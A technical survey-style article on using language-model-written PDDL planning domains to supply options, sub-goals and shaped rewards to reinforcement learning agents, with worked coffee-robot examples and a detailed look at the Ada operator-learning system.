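# Planning domains written by language models as task specifications for reinforcement learning agents

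## What is a planning domain, and why give one to a learning agent?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, works out a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal. The planner needs a description of the world to search through. The reusable part of that description, called the planning domain, defines the types of object that exist, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions that change those facts. A reinforcement learning agent starts without such a description and learns by trying actions and adjusting its behaviour according to a numerical reward. Since 2023, researchers have combined planning with reinforcement learning by having large language models write planning domains, which supply a learning agent with intermediate goals, rewards, or a whole simulated environment to train in.

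### PDDL and the rule for applying an operator

The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) set it out in *PDDL*, a manual for that year's planning competition. They wanted the language to express only the "physics" of a domain: its predicates, the possible actions, and their effects. It was not meant to include advice on which action suits which goal.

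A PDDL description consists of a domain, which defines the types, predicates and operators shared across tasks, and a problem, which gives the objects, initial state and goal of a particular task. A predicate is a statement about objects that is true or false in a state, such as `(open drawer1)`. An operator describes an action by its parameters, its preconditions (what must be true before the action can happen) and its effects (what the action makes true or false).

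Take a robot that has to fetch a coffee pod from a drawer and put it in a machine. Three operators are enough:

```
(define (domain coffee)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types drawer pod machine)
  (:predicates
    (open ?d - drawer)  (closed ?d - drawer)
    (in ?p - pod ?d - drawer)
    (holding ?p - pod)  (hand-empty)
    (loaded ?p - pod ?m - machine)
    (slot-empty ?m - machine))

  (:action open-drawer
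    :parameters (?d - drawer)
    :precondition (and (closed ?d) (hand-empty))
    :effect (and (open ?d) (not (closed ?d))))

  (:action pick-up-pod
    :parameters (?p - pod ?d - drawer)
    :precondition (and (open ?d) (in ?p ?d) (hand-empty))
    :effect (and (holding ?p)
                 (not (in ?p ?d)) (not (hand-empty))))

  (:action place-pod
    :parameters (?p - pod ?m - machine)
    :precondition (and (holding ?p) (slot-empty ?m))
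    :effect (and (loaded ?p ?m) (hand-empty)
                 (not (holding ?p)) (not (slot-empty ?m)))))

(define (problem make-coffee)
  (:domain coffee)
  (:objects drawer1 - drawer  pod1 - pod  machine1 - machine)
  (:init (closed drawer1) (in pod1 drawer1)
         (hand-empty) (slot-empty machine1))
  (:goal (loaded pod1 machine1)))
```

Names with a question mark are parameters, which the planner replaces with objects. The domain has both `open` and `closed` because many planners don't accept negation in preconditions.

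The rule for applying an operator is older than PDDL. It comes from STRIPS, the planning program that Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described in *STRIPS*. A state is the set of predicates that are true in it. An operator applies in state s if all its preconditions are in s, and the next state is

s′ = (s \ del) ∪ add

where del is the set of facts that the operator makes false (its delete effects) and add the set that it makes true (its add effects). In PDDL a delete effect appears as `(not ...)`. Applied to the problem above, the rule gives a plan of three steps:

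| Operator | Removes | Adds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-drawer | closed drawer1 | open drawer1 | open drawer1, in pod1 drawer1, hand-empty, slot-empty machine1 |
| pick-up-pod | in pod1 drawer1, hand-empty | holding pod1 | open drawer1, holding pod1, slot-empty machine1 |
| place-pod | holding pod1, slot-empty machine1 | loaded pod1 machine1, hand-empty | open drawer1, loaded pod1 machine1, hand-empty |

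Any fact that an operator does not mention stays as it was. The drawer is still open at the end because nothing closed it. This convention keeps domains short, but a missing effect can cause errors. If the author leaves `(not (in ?p ?d))` out of `pick-up-pod`, the pod is both in the robot's hand and in the drawer for the rest of the plan. Similarly, any fact that the author does not list in the initial state is false.

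The names have no meaning of their own. The online guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that only the initial state and the operators' effects determine when a predicate is true. A planner would work just as well with `(x17 d)` as with `(open drawer1)`, but a human reader or a language model sees an English word and easily assumes it means more than the domain defines.

### The learner's side of the same task

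For a reinforcement learning agent in this kitchen, the state is a list of numbers, such as the angles of the robot's joints and the position of the pod, rather than a set of predicates. Its actions are small movements of the arm. In *LEAGUE*, Cheng and Xu (2022) built a simulated task similar to the example, in which an arm fetches a pod from a closed cabinet, inserts it into a coffee machine, and shuts the lid and the cabinet. Their controller issues 20 commands a second, so half a minute of work takes 600 commands.

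After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The agent learns by changing its policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards, Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not know in advance how the environment responds to its actions or where the rewards are, so it has to find out by acting.

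Many tasks come with a sparse reward, which is zero everywhere except in goal states. Such a reward is simple to write, since it only requires recognising a finished task, but it is very hard to learn from. An agent that starts with random movements would have to open the drawer, grasp the pod and seat it in the machine, in that order, by accident before it received any reward.

Options shorten the search. Sutton, Precup and Singh developed the idea in the 1990s. An option is a policy with a start condition, which sets the states where the agent may begin it, and a stop condition, which sets the states where it ends. A second policy chooses which option to run. In the coffee task, this second policy makes three decisions, while the arm's controller makes 600.

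### From operators to options

An operator's preconditions and effects resemble an option's start and stop conditions, but the two are described in different terms. Preconditions refer to predicates such as `(open drawer1)`, while the robot has joint angles and camera images. An abstraction map α translates a raw state s into α(s), the set of predicates true in s.

Researchers have built this map, α, in several ways. *SDRL* (2018), a system for Atari games, used a pre-trained object recogniser and counted the key as picked up when its bounding box overlapped the character's. Cheng and Xu attach a true-or-false classifier to every predicate. When they moved their system to a physical robot, they read the positions of objects from printed markers, and the robot stacked three cubes on a target in 8 runs out of 10. The failures came from starting positions in which the camera could not see a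 marker. This is a fault in α, so correcting the operators would not have fixed it. PDDL cannot express α, so even if a language model writes a perfect domain, someone else still has to supply the map.

Given the map, Lee, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models*, define an option for each operator o:

- start in any raw state s where pre(o) ⊆ α(s);
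- stop in any raw state s where prv(o) ∪ eff(o) ⊆ α(s).

Here pre(o) and eff(o) are the preconditions and effects, and prv(o) contains the preconditions that the operator leaves unchanged. The notation treats each fact as a variable with a value, so a delete effect is a change of value and belongs to eff(o). The option for `pick-up-pod` can start wherever the drawer is open, the pod is in it and the hand is empty. It stops when the robot holds the pod and the drawer is still open, so a robot that grabs the pod but knocks the drawer shut has not finished.

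The operator doesn't specify how to get from start to stop, including details such as grip force or the path of the arm, so the agent has to learn this. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Based on Planning Operators* (2023) gives this lack of low-level detail as the reason for combining operators with reinforcement learning.

Systems differ in how closely the stop condition follows the effects. *SDRL* uses a strict condition, ending an option only when the whole symbolic state matches the one the plan predicts. Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately used a looser one. In their office example, the operator for delivering coffee has two add effects, that the robot has delivered the coffee and that it is at the office, but its option stops as soon as the robot is at the office. The robot can then use the same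 learned walk to deliver the mail. However, a loose condition can miss damage that a strict one would catch.

An operator's parameter list is useful too. Cheng and Xu show each skill only the objects its operator names, so a robot learning `pick-up-pod` would see the pod and the drawer but not the machine. In their two harder comparisons, stowing hammers and inserting pegs, this worked better than showing an otherwise identical system every object. It also let them change the goal without further training, with mixed results. On the hammer task, the average score fell from 0.94 on the training goal to 0.90 and 0.73 on two new ones. On the peg task, it rose to 1.00 for an easier goal and fell from 0.87 to 0.53 when the pegs swapped holes, which is hard to reconcile with their description of "little performance drop".

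### Why plans, and why language models

Illanes and colleagues trace the idea of directing a learning agent with symbolic plans to work by Ryan in 2002. Plans are attractive because they divide a long task with a sparse reward into short subtasks, each with its own end point, and because a user can change the task by writing a new goal condition while the agent keeps the skills it has.

They measured the first benefit in their own experiments. A robot in a small grid-world office learned four tasks in turn. On the last task, an agent that followed a plan needed 70,000 training steps to come within about ten steps of the best route. An agent with the same options but no plan needed at least 1,800,000 steps, about 26 times as many, to reach comparable quality. Both carried their skills over from the earlier tasks, so the comparison is fair. The slower agent ended up slightly better, five steps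 from the best route. Illanes and colleagues explain that this can happen because a plan rules out every policy that does not follow it, and the best policy may be one of those.

The symbolic model did not quite fit their other environment, a simplified Minecraft. An agent that carried wood across a tool bench turned it into a plank, even if it needed the wood for something else. Agents that followed a fixed sequence of steps still reached reasonable results after little training. But agents that could reorder the steps did no better than agents without a plan until the researchers added a monitor that checked during execution which part of the plan still applied.

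All this work required someone to supply the domain. Cheng and Xu assume that the predicates and operators already exist. Lee and colleagues concede that writing a domain can be difficult when the environment is complex or poorly understood. Those are the environments where help with learning is most wanted. Whoever writes the domain needs to know both PDDL and the task, and few people do. In *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, a survey of about 80 papers and reports, Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) call this reliance on specialised expertise "a major bottleneck".

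Attempts to extract planning models from text go back at least to 2018, but the domain-writing systems that Tantakoun and colleagues describe date from 2023 onwards. By then, general-purpose language models could produce code well enough to turn an English description into predicates and operators. Their training text very probably included PDDL. In *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that because translation into a formal language is now so much easier, the open questions for robotics are which language to use, where it comes from and how it connects to the physical world. The underlying semantics have not changed, and *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the STRIPS rule of 1971.

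### Incomplete models, guidance and specification

A domain that is easy to write may still be inaccurate. An incomplete model is a domain that lacks operators, preconditions, effects or predicates that matter in the real environment. For example, if we remove `(open ?d)` from the preconditions of `pick-up-pod` in the coffee domain, the planner returns a two-step plan in which the robot takes the pod out of a closed drawer.

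People write incomplete models as well. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a householder who tells a robot how to get through a locked door. The householder forgets that only one of several keys fits. The householder also doesn't know that the robot will need to recharge on the way, so the model has no predicate for the battery. Finally, the householder writes that the door stays ajar after the robot goes through, when it actually closes by itself. This is a hallucinated effect, meaning one that the operator includes but the environment does not produce. Guan and colleagues already had language models in mind as a source of such advice.

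How much harm an error does depends on what the domain is for. A domain used for guidance is meant to speed up learning, while a separate, trusted reward still defines the task. Suppose a person checks the machine and rewards the robot only when the pod sits properly in it. The domain then only suggests an order of work, and the robot with the faulty `pick-up-pod` wastes effort on a closed drawer, but nobody mistakes this for success. Guidance can still do harm, because an agent that isn't allowed to depart from a bad plan may never reach the goal, but that failure is visible in the reward.

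Specification is the use of a domain or goal to define success, with no separate reward to correct it. Here the robot succeeds when α(s) contains `(loaded pod1 machine1)`. If the domain has no predicate for which way up the pod is, a robot that loads it upside down still succeeds and gets no signal from which to learn to turn it over.

A system can use a domain as both specification and guidance. Illanes and colleagues compute the reward from the user's goal condition and use the plan to guide the agent towards that goal. If a kitchen robot is trained this way and α gives the wrong value for `(open drawer1)`, the error lengthens training or, at worst, blocks the task. A wrong value for `(loaded pod1 machine1)` changes what the robot learns to do, because the reward depends on it.

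## How does a written domain become a reward?

A PDDL domain contains no rewards, so researchers derive them in four main ways. They can reward the agent for achieving an operator's effects, for working through the steps of a plan, for getting closer to the end of the plan as measured by a potential function, or for making the goal formula true. All four rely on the abstraction map α to read predicates from the raw state.

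### Rewarding an operator's effects

The simplest method trains one skill per operator and rewards the skill when the operator's effects hold:

r(s, a, s′) = 1 if eff(o) ⊆ α(s′), and 0 otherwise.

The attempt ends as soon as the agent receives the reward of 1. A robot learning `open-drawer` gets this reward when α indicates that the drawer is open, regardless of how the robot opened it.

*SCALAR* (2026), which combines planning guided by a language model with learned skills, points out that many ordinary rewards already rely on a map from raw states to symbolic facts. A criterion like "craft an iron pickaxe" describes what is in the inventory, so whoever wrote the reward must have had a way to read the inventory from the raw state.

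This reward is coarse. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that many different raw states satisfy the same effects. A robot that pinches the pod by its rim earns the same reward of 1 as a robot that holds it squarely, even if only the square grip lets the robot push the pod into the machine. The `place-pod` skill then has to work from bad grips too, because the previous skill's reward did not discourage them.

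### Rewarding progress through a plan

A designer who wants a single policy for the whole task can reward the sub-goals of a plan in order. Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the sub-goals and k a counter that starts at 1:

r(s, k, s′) = 1 if Gₖ ⊆ α(s′), and 0 otherwise, where k rises by 1 each time the agent earns a reward.

The agent has to observe k as well as the state, because the same open drawer earns a reward of 1 the first time and 0 afterwards.

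The counter is easy to leave out, but without it the best policy may never finish the task. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 1 whenever an operator's effect becomes true, plus 1 for the finished coffee, and each operator takes one time step with γ = 0.9. Doing the task properly earns bonuses of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and a discounted final reward of 0.81, for a total of 3.52. Opening and closing the drawer forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or 5.26, so the best policy never makes coffee. Raising the final reward above about 3.15 would fix this example, but at γ = 0.99 it would have to exceed 48.

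*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) avoids the counter by rewarding position along the plan. Here the plan is a sequence of L raw states p₀, …, p_{L−1}, and the reward outside the target area is

(1 − Δ) · (k(s′) + 1)/L · g(d(p_{k(s′)}, s′)),

where k(s′) is the index of the plan state nearest to s′, d is the distance to it, and g falls from 1 as that distance grows. The factor 1 − Δ keeps the result below the reward of 1 that the agent gets inside the target. With four plan states and Δ = 0.1, an agent exactly on the third state receives 0.675. It receives this at every time step, so the method suits tasks in which the agent can stay in the target area and go on collecting 1s. If the episode ended at the target, waiting just short of it would be worth 6.75 at γ = 0.9, against 1 for finishing.

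Sub-goals can also be generated without operators. *LgTS* (Shukla, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave the language model LLaMA 2 only a list of objects and predicates, asked it for several sequences of states from start to goal, and merged these into a graph of sub-goals. In the paper's grid world, an agent had to fetch one of two keys, unlock a door and reach a green square without touching lava. One sequence in the example skips the key. The system tolerates such mistakes because it trains a separate policy for each link in the graph, with a reward for reaching the sub-goal at the end of the link, and gives most training time to the links where the agent is succeeding.

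Training several policies with the language model's graph succeeded in 92% of trials after about 4 million interactions with the environment. With a correct graph, the success rate was 94% after 2.7 million interactions. Shukla and colleagues also used the model's graph to train a single policy, rewarding it according to its distance from the goal node, but it never succeeded in 50 million interactions. They explain that the agent greedily went for one key and could not get from there to the door. A single policy rewarded from the correct graph succeeded in only 5% of trials, so the model's errors were not the main problem. Because the two methods differ in both the reward and the number of policies, we can't tell from these results which difference mattered more.

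### Potential-based shaping

A plain bonus goes wrong because the agent gains by moving forward and loses nothing by moving back. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which may learn to touch it, back off and touch it again instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace bugs of this kind to bonuses that do not come from a potential function. Their remedy is to keep the environment's own reward and add

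F(s, s′) = γV(s′) − V(s),

where the potential V is a function that gives every state a number. With a plan available, a natural choice for V(s) is minus the number of plan steps left.

At the start of the coffee task three steps are left, so V = −3. Opening the drawer earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2. Closing it again costs 0.7, because 0.9 × (−3) − (−2) = −0.7. Here is the full account for a robot that opens the drawer, closes it, and then does the task properly:

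| Step | V before | V after | F | F discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open drawer | −3 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.200 |
| close drawer | −2 | −3 | −0.7 | −0.630 |
| open drawer | −3 | −2 | 1.2 | 0.972 |
| pick up pod | −2 | −1 | 1.1 | 0.802 |
| place pod | −1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.656 |
| Total | | | | 3.000 |

A robot that goes straight through the task collects 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81, which is also 3. The totals agree because the sum telescopes. The potential of each state along the way appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. Over N steps only the ends remain:

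F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹F_{N−1} = γᴺV(s_N) − V(s₀).

V is 0 at the goal, so the total is −V(s₀) = 3 whatever the robot did in between. The detour still delays the real reward for the finished coffee, which reduces that reward's value from 0.81 on the direct route to 0.66.

Repeatedly opening and closing the drawer gains the robot nothing overall. The first two rows of the table add up to +0.57, but the robot is back where it began two steps later, and the shaping reward still ahead of it has shrunk by the same amount, from 3 to 0.81 × 3 = 2.43.

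The general result follows from the same cancellation. Write Q(s, a) for the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Shaping changes it to

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The subtracted term does not depend on the action, so the best action stays the same. Klassen (2016) adds, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, since every policy's value in a state changes by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing further about the environment, no other form of F is safe, because any other form makes a worse policy look best in some environment.

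For domains written by language models, the theorem is useful mainly because it doesn't require the plan behind V to be correct, or even possible. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) stress in *Calculus on MDPs* that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition dynamics. Wiewiora gives an intuition for this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showing that shaping with V produces the same updates as learning without shaping and adding V to the initial Q-values. A wrong domain therefore acts like a wrong initial estimate of the Q-values, which experience can correct.

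The guarantee covers which policy is optimal, not how quickly an agent finds it. It also depends on how episodes end. If a time limit stops the robot after 100 steps with three plan steps left, the leftover term γᴺV(s_N) at γ = 0.99 is about −1.1, which is larger in magnitude than the whole reward for making coffee. This term penalizes the robot for not finishing. If V instead counts the sub-goals achieved so far, the robot gets a bonus even though the task is unfinished. Designers can remove the distortion by setting V to 0 wherever an episode ends.

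V can sometimes be computed without a complete plan. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) uses a planner's heuristics, which use the operators to quickly estimate the distance to the goal. It first discounts the estimates, partly because the raw values caused numerical errors in training. With a reward of −1 per step, a distance of h steps becomes V = −(1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ), which never falls below −10 at γ = 0.9. Each step that reduces h by 1 then gets a shaping reward of exactly 1.

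The evidence that shaping speeds up learning is mixed. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes a study from before language models that built shaping rewards from a STRIPS plan and reported better policies, faster convergence and robustness to errors in the plan. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in speed on a simulated humanoid robot, although the shaped rewards were less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. It also observes that most reports of faster learning come from grid worlds and other small systems, and that robotics has mostly succeeded with direct bonuses that carry no guarantee.

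### Shaping with a plan from a language model

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Model-based Search* (Bhambri, Liu et al., 2024) tests whether a language model's plan can supply the potential. The model solves a simplified version of the task, and its plan shapes the reward for an agent learning the full version, where the environment rewards only the goal. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B.

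The tasks were simplified in two ways. The first was used for three small rooms from the BabyAI suite: DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to open a door; LavaGap, where it must avoid lava; and Empty-Random, where it only has to cross an empty room. The simplified versions removed the randomness but kept the agent's own actions, such as turning left or moving forward, and the grid was described to the model in words. The second was used for Household, Mario and Minecraft, which have longer tasks. In Mario, for instance, the character must collect two keys before climbing a ladder to a locked door. For these three environments, the prompt contained a PDDL domain and problem, and the model had to answer with a list of operators.

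The researchers supplied this PDDL, including all its predicates and operators, and the language models read it and wrote plans. Bhambri and colleagues mention, citing earlier work, that a language model could translate instructions into an approximate domain, but they do not report doing this. They also acknowledge that an ordinary planner could have found these plans. Their results are therefore evidence about plans written by language models, and only indirectly about generated domains.

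The supplied PDDL is also imprecise in places. The description of Household has the robot charge itself and then open the door, but the PDDL requires the door to be open before the robot charges. In Mario, no operator deletes any facts, so after the character goes down the tube, it is listed as being at both the top and the bottom.

Each model planned both with and without a verifier, a program that checked actions against the rules of the environment. The model wrote the whole plan at once when there was no verifier. Otherwise, it proposed one action at a time, and the verifier rejected impossible actions and prompted the model for another.

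In BabyAI, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o produced valid plans without the verifier, and only for the empty room. With the verifier, all four models crossed the empty room, but only GPT-3.5 solved DoorKey. Some valid plans were inefficient. GPT-3.5 took an average of 20 steps to cross the empty room with the verifier, compared with 5 in its successful runs without it.

On the PDDL tasks, models sometimes wrote complete plans without help, and the verifier did not reliably improve them. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that writing a whole plan is easier for some models than choosing one step at a time. The feedback may also have contributed, because the sample prompts for all three tasks tell the model to choose a "valid" action from a list that still includes the one the verifier has just rejected.

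The plans then shaped the rewards. In BabyAI, the agents learned with PPO and A2C, two standard algorithms that adjust a policy directly, and the potential rose along the plan's state-action pairs. In the other environments, the agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and the potential depended on how many sub-goal facts were true.

Bhambri and colleagues report the gains as learning curves and give no figure for the speed-up. In BabyAI, the gain was largest in DoorKey, smaller in LavaGap, and absent in the empty room. In Household, Mario and Minecraft, agents with a complete plan clearly outperformed the rest. Even a plan that reached only one sub-goal, out of five in Household and four in the other two, beat plain Q-learning. Partial plans did not help in BabyAI. This fits the idea that a symbolic sub-goal, such as having the key, is useful even without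 the rest of the plan, while half a list of turns and forward moves is not.

The Q-learning agent also explored less each time it reached a sub-goal of the plan, so some of its gain may come from this exploration schedule rather than from the reward.

More recent work uses stronger models and leaves out PDDL. *STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.0 for an ordered list of sub-goals and a function that assigns each state to a stage k. Its potential at time t is −(t/T)(1/k), where T is the maximum length of an episode, so it penalises time spent in the early stages. The agent learned from recorded data without acting in the environment. Shaping raised the same learning algorithm's success rate from 24% to 68% in the first of two simulated mazes and from 17% to 55% in the second. In the second maze, a simpler method that imitated the recorded behaviour using the same sub-goals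 did slightly better, at 58%, but took longer routes.

### The goal formula as the reward

In the work by Bhambri and colleagues, the environment decided whether the agent had succeeded. The remaining option is to let the PDDL goal G decide:

R(s′) = 1 if G ⊆ α(s′), and 0 otherwise.

Guan and colleagues use a reward of this form, which can come with the environment or be given by the user at the start of learning. They note that when it is the only reward, a policy's value is proportional to its probability of reaching a goal state. The agent therefore learns to make the formula true as reliably as it can.

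An error in the formula or the abstraction map can change what counts as success, but an error in an operator such as `pick-up-pod` cannot, because the operators do not appear in this reward. For example, if the user asks for coffee and a tidy kitchen, but the language model writes only `(loaded pod1 machine1)`, the robot gets no reward for shutting the drawer.

A basic PDDL goal describes only the final state, so it cannot express a requirement about how the agent gets there, such as never touching lava. Shukla and colleagues needed temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually", to state that rule in the correct version of their task.

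### Which rewards survive a wrong domain

Potential-based shaping is the safest use of a domain that nobody has fully checked. An error in the domain may slow learning, perhaps greatly, but the policy that is best under the environment's reward remains best when shaping is added. For example, if `pick-up-pod` lacks the precondition that the drawer is open, the planner counts two steps left both before and after the robot opens the drawer. Opening it then earns a shaping reward of 0.2, the same as standing still, so shaping doesn't help the robot learn this step. The best policy still includes the step, because the robot can't get the reward for coffee without opening the drawer.

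Bonuses for sub-goals are less safe, even on top of a trusted reward. If the agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly, it may abandon the task to do so. A counter that allows each bonus to be collected only once limits the damage, but the agent will still pursue an unnecessary sub-goal in the plan whenever the bonus outweighs the delay.

Rewarding a robot for achieving an operator's effects redefines the task for that skill. While the robot learns `pick-up-pod`, the written effects are the only standard of success. If a language model adds an operator and writes reward code for it, that code is likewise the only standard for the new skill. A trusted reward for the finished coffee can show that the chain of skills has failed, but it does not retrain the faulty skill unless the system passes that reward down to it.

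The goal formula defines the agent's task, so a mistake in the formula changes the task. Potential-based shaping cannot correct the mistake, because it preserves the optimal policies of the reward it is added to. If the formula omits a condition that the user cares about, shaping can at most help the agent learn to satisfy the incomplete formula sooner.

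## Can an agent build its set of operators from a language model's proposals?

Most of these rewards depend on a set of operators, which someone has to write. Ada (Action Domain Acquisition) builds this set from a language model's proposals. The agent tries to use the proposed operators, and Ada keeps the ones that succeed often enough. *Learning Adaptive Planning Representations with Natural Language Guidance* (Wong, Mao and colleagues, 2023) tested Ada with GPT-3.5 in two simulated environments. Mini Minecraft is a two-dimensional game in which the agent mines resources and crafts them into objects such as beds and swords. ALFRED is a benchmark of household chores, such as putting a clean apple on the dining table, in rooms that each contain over 100 objects.

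Ada's designers supply the predicates, the abstraction map α, and a few basic operators such as picking up and putting down. Each task comes with an English instruction and a goal check. The agent can't read the condition behind the check, but after acting it finds out whether it has met the condition. This check provides the only real reward, so Ada uses its operators as guidance.

### How Ada proposes operators

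Suppose the instruction is to bring a hot egg to the table. Ada first gives the language model the instruction and a list of the objects in the scene with their properties, and the model breaks the task into named actions, such as `pick-up` and `heat-object`. It can use names that aren't in the library yet. The worked examples in the prompt come from invented tasks that need other skills, such as grating an apple, so the model can't copy the operators it is supposed to find. Ada requests four decompositions for each unsolved task.

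Next, a program picks out the names that have no definition, in this case `heat-object`. The language model then writes up to three PDDL definitions for each new name, using only the predicates that the designers supplied.

GPT-3.5 often broke this last rule by inventing predicates and object types, or by giving predicates the wrong number of arguments. Ada deletes the invalid predicates and discards any operator left without a valid effect. This repair creates new errors, because a deleted predicate may have been a garbled version of a precondition that the operator needs. Wong and colleagues accept this and rely on the later trials to remove the damaged operators.

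The language model also translates the instruction into up to four candidate goal formulas. For this step, the prompt includes examples with their correct formulas, drawn from a tenth of the training tasks.

### From a proposal to a working skill

Ada passes the operators and each candidate goal to Fast Downward, a standard planner. Each operator in the resulting plan becomes a sub-goal, which consists of the operator's effects with the actual objects filled in. For `heat-object`, the sub-goal is that a particular egg is hot.

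Ada tries to reach each sub-goal in turn by searching over low-level actions. The search examines up to 1,000 possibilities per sub-goal in Minecraft but only 50 in ALFRED, where the simulator is slow. If the search fails on any sub-goal, Ada abandons the attempt. Otherwise, the agent carries out the whole sequence of actions and uses the hidden goal check to see whether it succeeded.

Whenever its search tries a sequence of actions, Ada also stores the sequence as a way to achieve whatever change it caused in the environment, even if the search had a different goal. This is called hindsight relabelling. Ada then replaces the specific objects with variables, so that a sequence for heating an egg can also be used to heat a potato. All operators share one store of these sequences, which serves as their controller. When it holds several sequences for the same sub-goal, Ada tries the most successful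 first.

Ada's controller is a table of counts rather than a neural network trained on rewards, although Wong and colleagues present Ada as a form of reinforcement learning. They found that the operators narrowed the search enough for a table to suffice. The results below are therefore evidence about proposing and selecting operators, but offer little evidence about how well a neural policy would learn from the same sub-goals.

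Ada goes through all the tasks twice. On the second pass, the prompts include the operators Ada has kept and the plans that solved earlier tasks, so the language model has examples from the actual environment to imitate.

### The filter

After each pass, Ada decides which operators to keep. For each one it counts b, the number of times the operator appeared in a plan, and s, the number of times the low-level actions reached its sub-goal. It keeps the operator if

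b > τ_b and s/b > τ_r,

where τ_b and τ_r are thresholds that the designers choose. As an illustration, set τ_b = 5 and τ_r = 0.5, and suppose the language model has proposed three operators for cleaning an object:

| Proposal | b | s | s/b | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe it with a towel | 12 | 0 | 0.00 | Reject |
| Rinse it in the sink | 20 | 17 | 0.85 | Keep |
| Rinse it in the sink, with an extra precondition | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | Reject |

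The counts are invented, but GPT-3.5 did propose cleaning objects with just a towel. That is reasonable in most kitchens, but in ALFRED an object becomes clean only after the agent washes it in a sink. The third operator succeeded in all three of its trials, but that is too few trials to pass the first threshold.

Ada also rejected redundant operators, which slow the planner down, and operators that lacked important preconditions. Plans built from operators with missing preconditions have too few steps, so the low-level search has too much to work out at each step.

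### Results

Wong and colleagues compared Ada with three other ways of using the same language model. In the first, the model only translates the goal, and the low-level search tries to reach it directly. In the second, the model writes the whole sequence of sub-goals itself. In the third, it writes skills as Python functions and sets the order in which they are called, much like the earlier Minecraft agent Voyager. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

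| Method | Mining | Crafting | Compositional | ALFRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal translation only | 31% | 9% | 9% | 21% |
| Sub-goals from the model | 33% | 36% | 6% | 2% |
| Python skills | 15% | 39% | 10% | 2% |
| Ada | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

The compositional tasks start with only raw resources and two tools, and their plans have up to 26 operators. Ada solved them without further training, using operators it had learned on the mining and crafting tasks. The standard deviations reported for the crafting and compositional sets, 7.5 and 4.1 points, must be a mistake, since both sets average 100%, which is possible only if every run scored 100%.

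The comparison with goal translation is the most informative because that method uses the same kind of translated goals and lacks only the operator library and what Ada builds on it. On ALFRED, the library adds 58 percentage points. The second method did badly because the language model failed to track the situation as the plan went on, such as whether the gripper was already full. GPT-3.5 was evidently much better at describing single actions than at ordering them, and Ada leaves the ordering to a planner.

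The learned operators also look right on inspection. Ada recovered seven of the eight operators in ALFRED's hand-written library in every run, with the same preconditions and effects. The exception was slicing, which the library allows with either of two kinds of knife. Ada sometimes learned this as two separate operators and sometimes found only one of them.

Wong and colleagues got the 79% after removing 27 of 250 ALFRED tasks because their instructions left out the object or the skill. They also used best-of scoring, which counts a task as solved if any candidate goal leads to success. A household robot without a hidden goal check would have to commit to one interpretation of "put it on the table", so its success rate would probably be lower.

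The correct goal was among the top four translations 92% of the time. If this figure covers the same tasks, Ada failed on at least 13% of them despite having the correct goal among its candidates. Wong and colleagues trace such failures mostly to low-level control, such as placing a tall bottle on a shelf, and occasionally to operators that were too narrow, as with the knives.

*Learning Grounded Action Abstractions from Language* (2024), the published version of the paper, repeats the experiments with GPT-4, a newer language model. Ada again solved every Minecraft task, but its success rate on ALFRED fell to 70%, while that of the method that writes Python skills rose from 2% to 11%. Ada still recovered all the required operators, so the drop probably comes from the goals or the low-level search.

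### What the filter can't detect

The filter measures how often the agent can bring about an operator's stated effects within the search limit. It doesn't check whether the action also does something else. The ALFRED library that Ada learned contains an example:

```
(:action CoolObject_0
  :parameters (?toolreceptacle - receptacle ?a - agent
               ?l - location ?o - object)
  :precondition (and
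    (receptacleType ?toolreceptacle FridgeType)
    (atLocation ?a ?l)
    (receptacleAtLocation ?toolreceptacle ?l)
    (holds ?a ?o))
  :effect (and (isCool ?o)))
```

The matching operator for the microwave has the single effect `(isHot ?o)`. Neither operator deletes the other's effect, so if a plan heats a potato and then chills it, the planner lists the potato as both hot and cold, and it would accept a request for such a potato. Both operators passed because each reliably achieves its stated effect. Human authors seem to have made the same omission, since the learned operators matched the hand-written ones.

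A harmful side effect can go undetected in the same way. If the microwave cracked every plate, the operator for heating a plate would still have a perfect score, because s depends only on the operator's own sub-goal and the plates would be hot. The hidden goal check would catch the problem only if the goal required the plate to be intact, and even then the failed task would not count against the operator.

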